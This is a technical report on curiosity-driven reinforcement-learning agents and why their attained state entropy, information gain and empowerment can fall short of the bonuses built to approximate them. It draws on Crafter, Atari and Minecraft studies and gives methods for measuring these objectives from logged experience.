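# Why curiosity-driven reinforcement-learning agents may not maximise the entropy or information gain they were built to seek

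## What a curiosity-driven agent is meant to maximise

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning is a group of machine-learning methods that reward a program, called an agent, for exploring its environment, either on top of a reward for some task or with no task at all. Designers usually begin with a quantity from information theory: how evenly the agent spreads its time over the situations it could be in, how much it learns about the way the environment works, or how much control its actions give it. They turn that quantity into a reward and train the agent on it, but the trained agent may not score high on the original quantity. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared people and agents in the video game Crafter and found that the agent with an entropy-based reward ended up with less entropy than the other reinforcement-learning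 agents.

Reinforcement learning describes an agent with a handful of terms. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, say the cell of a maze it occupies. At each step the agent takes an *action*, such as a move to the left. The environment then passes to a new state, with probabilities that researchers call its dynamics, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

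$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy so that its value goes up.

This only works if the agent comes across some reward. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a car has to get out of a valley. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which the agent earns +1 for escaping and nothing before that. An agent that starts out pushing at random almost never escapes, so it has no signal to learn from. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) notes more generally that methods that optimise the policy directly tend to do well when random sequences of actions reach a reward, and tend to fail when rewards are sparse. A designer can add smaller rewards along the way by hand, but only if they already know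 roughly what the agent should do to reach the goal.

The alternative is to reward exploration itself. Psychologists call a motive intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a student who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting (intrinsic) and a classmate who does it for the grade (extrinsic). In reinforcement learning, a task reward comes from the environment, whereas the agent calculates an intrinsic reward from its own observations and actions.

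### A short history

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) proposed a way to measure how much an experimenter learns from an experiment when the aim is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) used a related idea to build an agent with a world model, a component that predicts how the environment will react. The paper defined curiosity as the desire to improve that model.

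Schmidhuber's earlier design rewarded the agent whenever its model predicted wrongly. He saw that this fails in a partly random environment, because the agent settles on the parts that nobody can predict, where the model keeps making errors and never improves. This is the most famous failure of curiosity rewards, and it has been known for about as long as the rewards have existed. To avoid it, Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in the model's reliability instead. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly deterministic, the new agent's model reduced its error on the deterministic reactions up to ten times faster than under random search.

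Several later ideas are variations on this one. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, lists a 1995 agent whose reward was the relative entropy between its beliefs before and after an observation. In the 2000s Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, with Verena Hafner, proposed a drive to maximise learning progress, as *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* recounts. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises Oudeyer and Kaplan's classification of such rewards into knowledge-based ones, which depend on how well the agent can model its environment, and competence-based ones, which depend on what the agent can do. Empowerment, a measure of control that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is competence-based.

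Computing these rewards exactly requires either the true dynamics or a sum over every possible state, which is infeasible when the state is a camera image. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) used deep learning to approximate empowerment from pixels. A year later, VIME approximated information gain using neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights. In 2018, Hazan and colleagues studied the entropy of the states an agent visits.

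### State entropy

State entropy measures how evenly an agent's visits spread over the states it could be in. If $p(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, then

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s).$$

An agent that divides its time equally between four rooms has $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the highest possible value for four rooms. An agent that spends 97% of its time in the first room and 1% in each of the others has $H \approx 0.17$, even though it visits all four.

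The formula does not specify which visits $p$ covers, and researchers define it differently. Hazan and colleagues use the distribution of states that a policy produces, with later steps discounted. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, use the steady state, the share of visits each state receives over a long run. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) uses even coverage within one finite trajectory as the goal, and its example is an agent that passes through every state once in its first 15 steps. Lidayan and colleagues pool an agent's visits across all its episodes. These definitions can give very different entropies. If an agent spends the first half of training in one room and the second half in another, its pooled entropy over the two rooms is $\ln 2$, but the distribution its policy produces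 at either time has zero entropy.

State entropy is also easy to confuse with action entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices in a given state. Many ordinary training methods add a small reward for action entropy to keep the policy from becoming rigid too early. An agent can have high action entropy and low state entropy, or the reverse. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at each step to go left or right along a long corridor has maximum action entropy, but after 100 steps it is typically only about ten cells from where it started. An agent that walks back and forth between the ends has zero action entropy, if the state includes the direction it faces, but it covers the corridor almost evenly.

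The term "state entropy" can also mislead. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes a proposal that rewards agents for action entropy and state entropy as two separately weighted terms. The state term there is the uncertainty of the next state given the current state and action, which is the randomness of the environment at one step. It can be high even if the agent never leaves one noisy part of the environment.

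### Information gain, and two kinds of uncertainty

Information gain needs a notion of what the agent believes. A belief in this sense is a probability distribution over possible versions of the dynamics, which the parameter $\Theta$ labels. The belief has an entropy, high when many versions remain plausible and zero when only one does. The expected information gain of an action $a$ is the drop in that entropy which the agent can expect from seeing the next state $s'$:

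$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = H(\Theta \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[H(\Theta \mid h, a, s')\big],$$

where $h$ is the agent's history so far. This is Lindley's criterion with the agent's next action in the role of the experiment.

Suppose a lever opens a door on either 10% or 90% of pulls, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the 10% version. The entropy of its belief is 0.500 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the agent pulls the lever and the door stays shut, which it expects with probability 0.74, the entropy falls to 0.124. If the door opens, the agent becomes less certain and the entropy rises to 0.617. The expected entropy after a pull is 0.252, so the expected information gain is 0.248. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) states the general rule that observing reduces entropy on average, though not for every outcome.

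That rise matters to anyone who checks an agent step by step, because a single negative number doesn't mean that learning has failed. Houthooft and colleagues avoid negative numbers by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one, which measures how far the belief moved in either direction. For the lever, the divergence is 0.136 if the door stays shut and 0.566 if it opens. The average, weighted by how likely the agent believes each outcome to be, is again 0.248.

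The same quantity can take a second form, which *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Houlsby and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = H(S' \mid h, a) - \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[H(S' \mid h, a, \Theta)\big].$$

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen next. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true dynamics. For the lever, these are 0.573 and 0.325, and their difference is 0.248, as before.

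The 0.248 is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove. The 0.325 is *aleatoric* uncertainty, randomness in the environment that remains however much data the agent collects. After a few hundred pulls the agent will know which lever it has, and its epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero, but the door will surprise it as often as before. An agent that maximised information gain exactly would then stop pulling, while one rewarded for surprise itself would continue. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built this contrast into a grid world with patches of slippery ice. An agent can learn the odds of sliding each way from an ice cell, but not which way it will slide next time.

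### Empowerment

Empowerment measures control. Mohamed and Rezende define the empowerment of a state $s$ as the largest mutual information between a sequence of actions $A$ that starts there and the state $S'$ where it ends:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega}\, I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{\omega}\,\big[H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\big].$$

The maximum is over all probability distributions $\omega$ on the action sequences. In communication theory, this is the capacity of a channel, with actions as the messages sent and outcomes as the signals received. Kiefer interprets the two terms as variety and controllability, meaning that many outcomes should be possible and the action should determine which one occurs.

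In a hall with four buttons, each of which reliably takes the agent to a different room, empowerment over one step is $\ln 4$. In a locked cell, where no action moves the agent anywhere, it is zero. It is also zero if each of the four buttons sends the agent to one of the four rooms at random, because the agent's choice of button then has no effect on where it ends up, even though the rooms it reaches are as varied as in the first hall.

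An unvisited ice cell has a different value under each of the three objectives. Under state entropy, it is as good as any other unvisited cell, because only visits count. Under information gain, it is valuable until the agent has learned the odds of sliding, and then worthless. Under empowerment, it has little value from the start, or at least once the agent's model accounts for the slipperiness. Mantiuk and colleagues ran agents on each kind of reward for 10,000 steps in their grid world. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states and often died by sliding into lava, while the one that sought empowerment alone never left its starting state.

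Researchers disagree about whether a drive for control can also serve as a drive to learn. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes both the objection that maximising empowerment doesn't imply maximising information gain and the reply that an agent needs an accurate model before it can control anything. The paper's experiment gave the reply some support. Results in the grid world suggest that this support may depend a good deal on the environment and on how the agent computes its reward.

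### From the objective to the exploration people wanted

A training algorithm can't use any of these quantities directly. It needs a number at every step, but state entropy is a property of the whole distribution of visits. Counting visits is easy in a maze, but Walker2D, a simulated walker, takes 26 numbers to describe its states and actions. Houthooft and colleagues point out that even ten bins per number would mean a table with $10^{26}$ entries. Information gain is also hard to compute, because finding the exact new belief requires an integral over every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Houthooft and colleagues therefore kept an approximate belief, measured how far each step moved it, rescaled the result against recent values, and added it to the task reward with an adjustable weight.

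The quantity a curiosity-driven agent is meant to maximise differs from the reward it receives, so this report uses separate terms for them. The *objective* is the information-theoretic quantity, such as state entropy. The *bonus*, or intrinsic reward, is the number the agent receives at each step as a stand-in for the objective. The *attained objective* is the value of the objective computed afterwards from the agent's recorded experience. An *exploration score* is a separate measure of how well the agent explored, such as the share of a map it covered or the number of achievements it unlocked.

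Researchers choose an objective, derive a bonus from it, and train a policy on that bonus. They then measure the policy's behaviour and hope that a high measurement goes with the exploration they wanted. A mismatch can arise at any of these steps.

| Link | How a gap can open | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective to bonus | The bonus approximates the objective poorly, or rewards randomness as if it were learning | A different bonus or a better estimator |
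| Bonus to policy | The learning algorithm doesn't find a policy that earns much bonus | A change of algorithm, settings or training time |
| Policy to behaviour | The recorded run differs from the conditions of training, or covers only part of it | Recording under the right conditions, and for long enough |
| Behaviour to measurement | The measurement uses too little data, or a different rule for which situations count as the same state | A corrected measurement; the agent may be fine |
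| Attained objective to exploration | The agent attains the objective and still explores badly | A different objective |

The remedies aren't interchangeable, and the wrong one can make things worse. Longer training may help an agent whose algorithm hasn't yet found the states with a high bonus. But if the bonus rewards unpredictable images, longer training may only make the agent better at finding a "noisy TV", the field's name for any endless source of such images.

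Published results often test only one link. Houthooft and colleagues judged their agents mainly by task reward, excluding the bonus. Their results are good evidence that the bonus helped the agents solve tasks with sparse rewards, but weaker evidence that they gained more information than other agents, because task reward doesn't measure information gain. In the Crafter study, Lidayan and colleagues computed state entropy, information gain and empowerment from the recorded play of both people and agents, and kept five exploration scores separate from these measures.

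## What agents attained in Crafter, Atari and Minecraft

Matusch, Ba and Hafner computed the three objectives from recorded play before Lidayan and colleagues did. Their paper, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), covers agents in three Atari games and Minecraft, and its results differ a good deal from those in Crafter. In the Atari games, agents trained only on a bonus attained more entropy than an agent trained on the game's score or one that acted at random. In Minecraft, the random agent attained the most entropy.

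### The Crafter experiment

Crafter, which Danijar Hafner released in 2021, resembles a small Minecraft on a grid. The player gathers resources, uses them to restore food, water and energy, and builds tools. When the player's health reaches zero, the episode ends and a new one begins on a new map with an empty inventory. The game counts *achievements*, some of which depend on others within the same episode. For example, the player must collect enough wood before placing a crafting table.

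Lidayan and colleagues analysed the play of 24 adults from the Berkeley campus and 26 children recruited at a museum. They had recruited 51 children aged six and over, but excluded those under eight because the game was too hard for them. Each person watched a short video about the buttons and could then play for up to 20 minutes. The researchers didn't mention a goal or show a score, because they wanted to see what people do without being told what to do. Many players already knew this kind of game, as 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

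The researchers compared these people with four agents:

- NovelD earns a bonus inspired by information gain, which is large at the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations.
- APT earns a bonus for state entropy, which it estimates from the distances between states in an abstract representation.
- The task-reward agent earns 1 for each achievement the first time it unlocks it in an episode, plus or minus 0.1 when its health goes up or down.
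- The random agent does nothing on 47.5% of its steps, which matches how often people acted, and otherwise picks any action with equal probability.

The first three agents all learned with Rainbow DQN, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. They trained for one million steps, and the share of actions chosen at random fell from 100% to 1% over the first 250,000. The researchers trained each agent 13 times, with a different random initialisation (a *seed*) each time. All three agents received the player's status, the inventory and the labels of the cells in view, so they didn't have to learn to recognise a tree from pixels.

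According to the notes that Lidayan and colleagues published with their data, they recorded five evaluation episodes after every 20,000 training steps, for a total of 250 per seed. They analysed 25 of these, spread evenly over training, because the human players had played between 5 and 28 episodes each. An agent's attained entropy in this study therefore pools the behaviour of its untrained, half-trained and fully trained policies, and isn't the entropy of the final policy alone.

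To compute the objectives, the researchers treated two situations as the same state if the player faced the same kind of cell, carried the same inventory and had just had the same increase in status, if any. They left out steps on which the player only moved. They calculated entropy from the share of visits to each state. They scored information gain as $\ln(1+N)$ for an action tried $N$ times in a state, so the first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10. For empowerment, they used the recorded outcomes to estimate how far a player's actions determined what happened next. All of these numbers depend on how much play goes into them and, as the researchers warn, on which situations count as one state.

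### Who attained what

The significant differences between the groups were as follows.

| Comparison | State entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults and all agents | Adults higher | Adults higher | Adults higher |
| Children and agents | Children higher or level | Children higher | NovelD and task-reward agent higher than children |
| NovelD and task-reward agent | Level | NovelD higher | Level |
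| APT and the other two trained agents | APT lower | APT lower | APT lower |

Of the three trained agents, only APT had a bonus meant to approximate state entropy, yet it attained the least state entropy. Lidayan and colleagues call this surprising. They report no test of APT against the random agent, so the study doesn't establish that the bonus made APT do worse than random behaviour.

NovelD did better, gaining more information than the task-reward agent, in line with the purpose of its bonus. But it had no advantage in entropy or empowerment over that agent, which was rewarded only for achievements. Part of the reason may be how the study defines a state. Every new item in the inventory makes a new state, and achievements in Crafter largely consist of collecting and making things. An agent that pursues achievements therefore also raises its state entropy, even though its reward doesn't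 include entropy.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. A person who sees a tree and a pickaxe already has some idea of what to do with them, while the agents start with no such knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues found that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions with the game to reach exploration scores similar to people's. People took about 500 steps in their first 100 seconds. At that rate, 20 minutes of play comes to some 6,000 steps, and the agents' million steps are about 170 times as many. This gap in efficiency could come from prior knowledge, the learning algorithm or the bonus. The comparison between APT and the task-reward agent is easier to interpret, because they had the same inputs, algorithm and amount of training, and differed only in their reward.

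Even so, that comparison doesn't show whether APT's bonus or its learning algorithm was at fault. The bonus may measure diversity in a representation that has little to do with inventories and crafting tables. Or the bonus may be fine, and Rainbow DQN may not have found a policy that earns much of it within a million steps. The total bonus APT collected over training could help tell these explanations apart, but the study reports only attained objectives and exploration scores. Lidayan and colleagues suggest better ways of approximating entropy and empowerment and building them into agents. This would help if the bonus is at fault, but might do very little if the algorithm is.

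As play went on, entropy rose quickly in every group and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. People's information gain per episode fell as they used up the easy discoveries, but it stayed above every agent's.

People who attained higher objective values also tended to explore better. The five exploration scores are the share of achievements a player unlocked in an average episode, the share unlocked over all episodes, the share of the map visited, and how broadly and how deeply the player progressed through the tree of achievements. Adults beat NovelD and APT on all five. The task-reward agent beat NovelD and APT on most of them and matched adults on achievements per episode, a score that is nearly the same as its reward.

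### Low levels and missing correlations

Saying that an agent "fails to track" its objective can mean that it attains a low value of that objective compared with people, other agents or random behaviour, as APT does in Crafter. It can also mean that the attained value, such as a run's entropy, doesn't correlate with the run's exploration score.

The entropy an agent reaches does not determine how strongly entropy correlates with achievements across its runs. Suppose people typically reach an entropy of 2.0 in some game, while 13 runs of an agent all end between 1.0 and 1.2, and the runs nearer 1.2 unlock more achievements. The agent's entropy is low, but the correlation is strong. If all 13 runs instead ended between 1.9 and 2.1, and the number of achievements were unrelated to entropy within that range, the agent would attain its objective even though there was no correlation.

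Low entropy or information gain suggests a problem with the bonus, the learning algorithm or the measurement. If the amount attained doesn't correlate with the exploration people wanted, a better optimiser won't fix that. However, a real correlation may not show up in the data if an agent's runs are all nearly alike or there are only a few of them.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The Crafter study's claims about agents have changed, and most of the changes concern correlation, so it helps to keep these meanings apart. The same six researchers presented the work at three workshops of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, before the 2025 paper. At least three incompatible accounts of the results circulated.

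*What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reprints the abstract of a paper on human and agent exploration. The researchers report that human exploration correlates with entropy, information gain and empowerment, but that the exploration of agents given an exploration bonus does not consistently correlate with these measures. They call this surprising because the agents were designed to optimise approximations of entropy or information gain. CHAI dates the paper's first publication to 20 October 2023 and its talk at a workshop on intrinsically motivated learning to 16 December.

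An agent that optimises entropy should attain high entropy. Whether runs with more entropy also unlock more achievements depends on the game at least as much as on the agent.

A co-author's website has a different abstract of *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023) for the same workshop. In that version, exploration success correlates with entropy and empowerment in both people and agents, but with information gain only in people. In a third abstract, Du, Kosoy and colleagues (2023) report that the objectives consistently correlate with exploration success in both people and agents, and that all agents score well below adults on the objectives, especially information gain.

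| Version | Correlation with exploration in people | Correlation with exploration in agents | Levels in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published October 2023 | All three objectives | Not consistent | Not mentioned |
| 2023, order unknown | All three objectives | Entropy and empowerment | Not mentioned |
| 2023, order unknown | Consistent | Consistent | Well below adults |
| 2025 paper | Entropy and empowerment | Not tested | Below adults on all three |

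The claims can't be sorted by workshop either, because listings for the same workshop disagree. For the workshop on information theory in cognitive systems, Gopnik, Abbeel and colleagues claim in one listing of *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* that agents' exploration correlates with entropy and empowerment, but in another they claim no consistent correlation. Du and colleagues also have two conflicting abstracts for the workshop on open-ended learning. They write in one that agent exploration doesn't correlate with the objectives as human exploration does, and in the other that it does. Some listings may have kept the originally submitted abstract while others used a revised one. The claim of no consistent correlation would then be the oldest, which fits its date, but the listings don't confirm this explanation.

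In the March 2025 paper, Lidayan and colleagues tested correlations separately for adults and children. They plotted each type of agent only as an average with a spread and fitted no line to the agents, so they neither confirmed nor withdrew any of the earlier claims about correlation in agents. They did drop one claim about people: achievement-based scores still correlate with entropy and empowerment, but no longer with information gain, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying many actions that have no effect.

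The researchers give no reason for this change. The number of participants, their ages, the exploration scores or the rule for what counts as a state could each have made the difference, but the 2023 abstracts don't include these details, so a comparison with the 2025 paper can't show which did. The written definition of empowerment also changed. An earlier text of the 2025 paper has a formula for a single capacity over all recorded transitions, while in the revision of 27 May 2025 Lidayan and colleagues compute empowerment for each state and add up the results. Both texts report the same differences between the groups, so the older formula may have been a loose description of the same calculation.

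Citing the study for the claim that agents' exploration doesn't correlate with their objectives therefore means relying on a 2023 workshop version that other versions contradict. The claim about levels is more consistent across versions. Du and colleagues made it in 2023, the 2025 paper repeats it with more detail, and no other version contradicts it.

### Atari and Minecraft, 2020

To evaluate a new objective, researchers normally have to build and train an agent around it, which is slow. Matusch and colleagues therefore proposed training a varied set of agents once, storing all of the agents' experience, and calculating any objective of interest from the stored data.

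They used seven agents. One never acted, one acted at random, and one trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. The other four combined PPO with an exploration bonus. Two of them used random network distillation (RND), where the bonus is a network's error in imitating a fixed random network on the current image. The other two used ICM, where the bonus is the error in predicting features of the next image. In each pair, one agent trained on the bonus alone and the other on the bonus plus the task reward.

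All seven agents played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge for 100 million frames each. The Minecraft simulator was slower, so the researchers ran its wood-chopping task for only 12 million frames per agent and left out both versions of ICM. The 26 pairs of agent and environment took about 2.1 billion steps in total. Each agent had only one run in each environment, compared with 13 in the Crafter study, so small differences between agents could be chance.

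To count states, the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels, and treated images that matched after shrinking as the same state. These are the entropies they found, rounded to two decimals.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.00 | 6.70 | 1.90 | 9.41 |
| Random | 7.93 | 12.42 | 7.18 | 16.23 |
| Task reward only | 15.07 | 12.68 | 7.18 | 15.38 |
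| ICM bonus only | 16.22 | 16.66 | 7.91 | not run |
| RND bonus only | 16.00 | 17.00 | 8.44 | 14.80 |
| ICM bonus and task reward | 16.64 | 14.62 | 7.11 | not run |
| RND bonus and task reward | 15.00 | 15.74 | 7.49 | 15.06 |

In all three Atari games, both agents trained only on a bonus attained more entropy and more information gain than the task-reward agent and the random agent. This is good evidence that bonuses can do what their designers intend, and it counts against any general claim that curiosity-driven agents fall short of their objectives.

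Matusch and colleagues write that agents without task reward had the highest entropy in every environment except Minecraft, and they suggest that a task reward distracts agents from seeking entropy. But their own results show that ICM with the task reward had the highest entropy in Breakout, at 16.64, compared with 16.22 without it. Their explanation does fit Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, where adding the task reward lowered entropy for both types of bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, it brought ICM slightly below the random agent, but the difference is too small to mean much from a single run.

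Minecraft is the exception. The random agent led on both entropy and information gain, and RND without task reward came last among the agents that acted at all. Since entropy is a logarithm, the difference of 1.42 in entropy corresponds to an even spread over roughly four times as many images. Matusch and colleagues think the random agent got its score by swinging the camera about, since every new viewing angle makes a new image.

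The numbers support them. A recording of 12 million frames can't have an entropy above $\ln 12{,}000{,}000 \approx 16.30$, which it reaches only if no two frames count as the same state. The random agent came close to that maximum, at 16.23, so nearly every frame it saw counted as new, and any other kind of exploration could hardly have raised the measure further. RND without task reward had an empowerment of 0.29, against 0.08 for the random agent, and collected slightly more wood per step. Its entropy may have been lower simply because it spent less time spinning around, so entropy alone can't show that the bonus backfired.

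The different results in Atari and Crafter can't be confidently attributed to the type of bonus, because the studies differed in almost every other respect too. APT rewards entropy through distances between states, while RND and ICM reward prediction errors. But the Atari agents also had a hundred times as much experience, learned with PPO instead of Rainbow DQN, and were evaluated with a measure that counted images rather than inventories. NovelD, which builds its bonus on RND, had no advantage in entropy in Crafter. It is also unclear from these two studies alone whether APT would have done well in Atari.

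### Correlations with reward and with human play

Matusch and colleagues mainly studied how each objective correlated with two outside measures, task reward and *human similarity*. Neither is quite a measure of exploration. Human similarity is the number of images that appear in both the agent's experience and recordings of people playing the same game, divided by the number that appear in either. They didn't compute the objectives for people, so their study can't show whether agents score lower than people on them.

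Across all 26 pairs, the correlations were as follows (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none).

| Objective | With human similarity | With task reward |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Task reward correlated with human similarity at 0.67. The researchers conclude that entropy and information gain capture human-like behaviour better than task reward does, and recommend them for building agents that behave like people. Entropy and information gain were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.95, while empowerment was more distinct.

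The correlation with task reward varied widely between games. For entropy, it was 0.85 in Breakout but 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to complete long, exact sequences of actions to earn any reward. In that game, RND with the task reward earned about 20 times as much reward per step as RND without it, and had less entropy.

The correlations with human similarity are less reliable than they look because they include an agent that never acts. That agent scores at or near the bottom on every measure, and one such extreme point can produce a high correlation by itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, entropy and human similarity correlate at 0.83 across the seven agents, but the published values for the other six give a correlation of about 0.05. Excluding the inactive agent also lowers the correlation from 0.89 to about 0.62 in Seaquest and from 0.96 to about 0.80 in Breakout. In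 Minecraft, the correlation between entropy and task reward is 0.98 with the inactive agent and slightly negative without it.

These recalculated figures are rough because only four to six agents remain in each environment. But they suggest that the pooled correlation of 0.89 partly reflects the difference between agents that act and agents that do nothing. If so, higher entropy among active agents is a much weaker sign of human-like play than 0.89 implies, and in Montezuma's Revenge it seems to be hardly a sign at all.

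## How to compute the attained objective from an agent's experience

The figures for Crafter, Atari and Minecraft all came from recorded play, and the same calculation works for any agent with a log of its experience:

1. Log each transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state.
2. Fix a state representation, the rule that decides which situations count as the same state.
3. Count how often each transition occurs.
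4. Compute state entropy, information gain and empowerment from the counts.
5. Repeat the calculation for a random agent and for an agent trained on a task reward.

Each step involves choices that can make a sound agent appear to miss its objective, or make a failing one look fine.

### The log

Storing the raw state is useful because researchers often want to try a second representation later. Lidayan and colleagues recorded the complete state of the game world at every step of their participants' play. Storing images takes a lot of space, and the experience that Matusch and colleagues stored comes to about nine terabytes.

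Each entry also needs the seed, the episode, the training step and the bonus the agent received. Without episode numbers, the jump from a player's death to the start of a new map looks like an ordinary transition. If the environment sometimes overrides the agent, the log should hold both the chosen action and the one that took effect. In Matusch and colleagues' study, the Atari games repeated the agent's previous action instead of the chosen one on a quarter of steps, so an estimate of empowerment from chosen actions includes that randomness.

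### Which situations count as the same state

Suppose one agent spends equal time at each of 100 positions and never picks anything up. Another stands still and makes ten items, spending equal time with each of the ten resulting inventories. Their state entropies depend on whether the state representation includes position, inventory or both.

| State representation | Walking agent | Crafting agent |
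|---|---|---|
| Position | ln 100 ≈ 4.61 | 0 |
| Inventory | 0 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |
| Position and inventory | ln 100 ≈ 4.61 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |

Including everything isn't a neutral choice either. The walking agent wins in the last row only because this world has more positions than inventories.

The Crafter measure, which counts inventories and leaves out movement, is close to the second row. The agents earned their bonuses in other representations, and their input included every cell in a 9-by-8 window. An agent that sought variety in the visible landscape could earn a large bonus by wandering, but the measure would include hardly any of that variety. Computing entropy in both the common representation and the agent's own would distinguish this case from a failure to explore.

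The representation also has to be the same for every agent in a comparison. Matusch and colleagues computed the cut-offs between their four brightness levels from all the agents' images together, and also tried separate cut-offs for each agent. One of their measures of information gain correlated with task reward at 0.55 with shared cut-offs and at 0.37 with separate ones, although the agents' behaviour was the same.

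Continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, need a grid or some other estimator. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) divided each dimension into 50 bins. This gives 2,500 cells in two dimensions, which an agent can visit many times, but about 39 trillion in eight, where almost every visit would be to a new cell. For its eight-dimensional task, *SUN* therefore estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring states.

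A grid is too fine if an agent's entropy is close to $\ln n$, the maximum for $n$ steps, because the measure then can't distinguish that agent from a better explorer. This happened with the random agent in Minecraft.

### Three ways to count information

The analyst can compute state entropy directly from the share of visits to each state. Information gain is harder to compute because the agent's log doesn't contain a belief, so the analyst has to supply one, or something that behaves like one.

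The Crafter study's measure, the sum of $\ln(1+N)$ over all state–action pairs, takes little compute, but it ignores what happened after each action. It counts a coin toss and a push against a wall equally, even though an agent learns different things from them.

Matusch and colleagues started from an explicit belief, a Dirichlet distribution over the possible next states. It starts flat, with every set of outcome probabilities equally plausible, and becomes more concentrated as outcomes accumulate. Information gain is the drop in the belief's entropy. If there are $K$ possible next states and an action has led to the same one all $N$ times it was tried, the belief's probability that it will do so again is $(1+N)/(K+N)$. Ten repetitions raise this to 92% when $K$ is two, but it takes about a million repetitions to reach 50% when $K$ is a million.

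This has a strange effect when $K$ is large, as the table shows by comparing an agent that repeats one transition 100 times with one that tries 100 different state–action pairs once each.

| Measure of information gain | One transition, 100 times | 100 pairs, once each |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of counts | 4.6 | 69.3 |
| Dirichlet belief, 2 possible next states | 3.6 | 19.3 |
| Dirichlet belief, 1,000,000 possible next states | 97.3 | 42.3 |
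| The same belief, counting each transition once | 0.4 | 42.3 |

In the third row, the agent that keeps doing the same thing gains more than twice as much information as the one that explores. A similar effect probably explains a result in Matusch and colleagues' appendix, where the Dirichlet measure with full counts correlated with human similarity at −0.36. They chose to count each transition once, which raised the correlation to 0.79. Using either the logarithms or the square roots of the counts gave 0.84.

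They counted each transition only once because the games are nearly deterministic. More than 80% of the image-action pairs in their data led to only one next image. In such a game, seeing a transition once is enough to learn it. In a random environment, the same rule would credit the agent for every new outcome of the same random event, so it suits only environments with little noise.

### Two measures of empowerment

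The two studies also measured different kinds of control. For each state, Lidayan and colleagues computed the most control the agent could have had, given the outcomes it had seen, and treated untried actions as equally likely to lead anywhere. Matusch and colleagues computed the mutual information between the actions the agent actually took and what followed. In the hall with four buttons that lead to four rooms, an agent that presses each button once and then keeps pressing only one of them has an empowerment of $\ln 4$ by the first method and close to zero by the second.

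Lidayan and colleagues then added up the values for all states. An agent that has visited twice as many states, with the same control in each, gets twice the total. This may partly explain why empowerment rose with entropy in their data.

Small samples inflate estimates of empowerment. If each of the four buttons leads to a random room, true empowerment is zero. But if an agent presses each button once, the estimate will be above zero unless all four presses happen to lead to the same room.

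### How much experience goes into the calculation

Information gain per step falls as a record gets longer, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose an agent divides its time evenly among ten state–action pairs. After 100 steps it has tried each pair ten times, and the log-count measure gives

$$\frac{10\ln(1+10)}{100}\approx 0.24$$

per step. After 10,000 steps it gives $10\ln(1001)/10{,}000\approx 0.007$. Comparing a person's 20 minutes with an agent's million steps would therefore make almost any agent look incurious.

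Lidayan and colleagues sampled 25 episodes per agent, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some people played as few as five. If every episode lasts 100 steps, the agent in the example scores 0.079 per step over five episodes and 0.022 over 25. Episodes also differ in length because agents that die early have shorter ones, and leaving out movement removes more steps from some players than from others.

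Subsampling also introduces an error in the opposite direction, because the counts leave out everything the agent did between the sampled episodes. An action it has taken thousands of times in training can still look almost new in the second or third sampled episode, so the calculation credits the agent with information it already had. It is hard to say which error is larger in the Crafter data. A fairer comparison would cut every record to the same number of counted steps and plot the objective against steps, to show whether the ranking depends on the cut-off.

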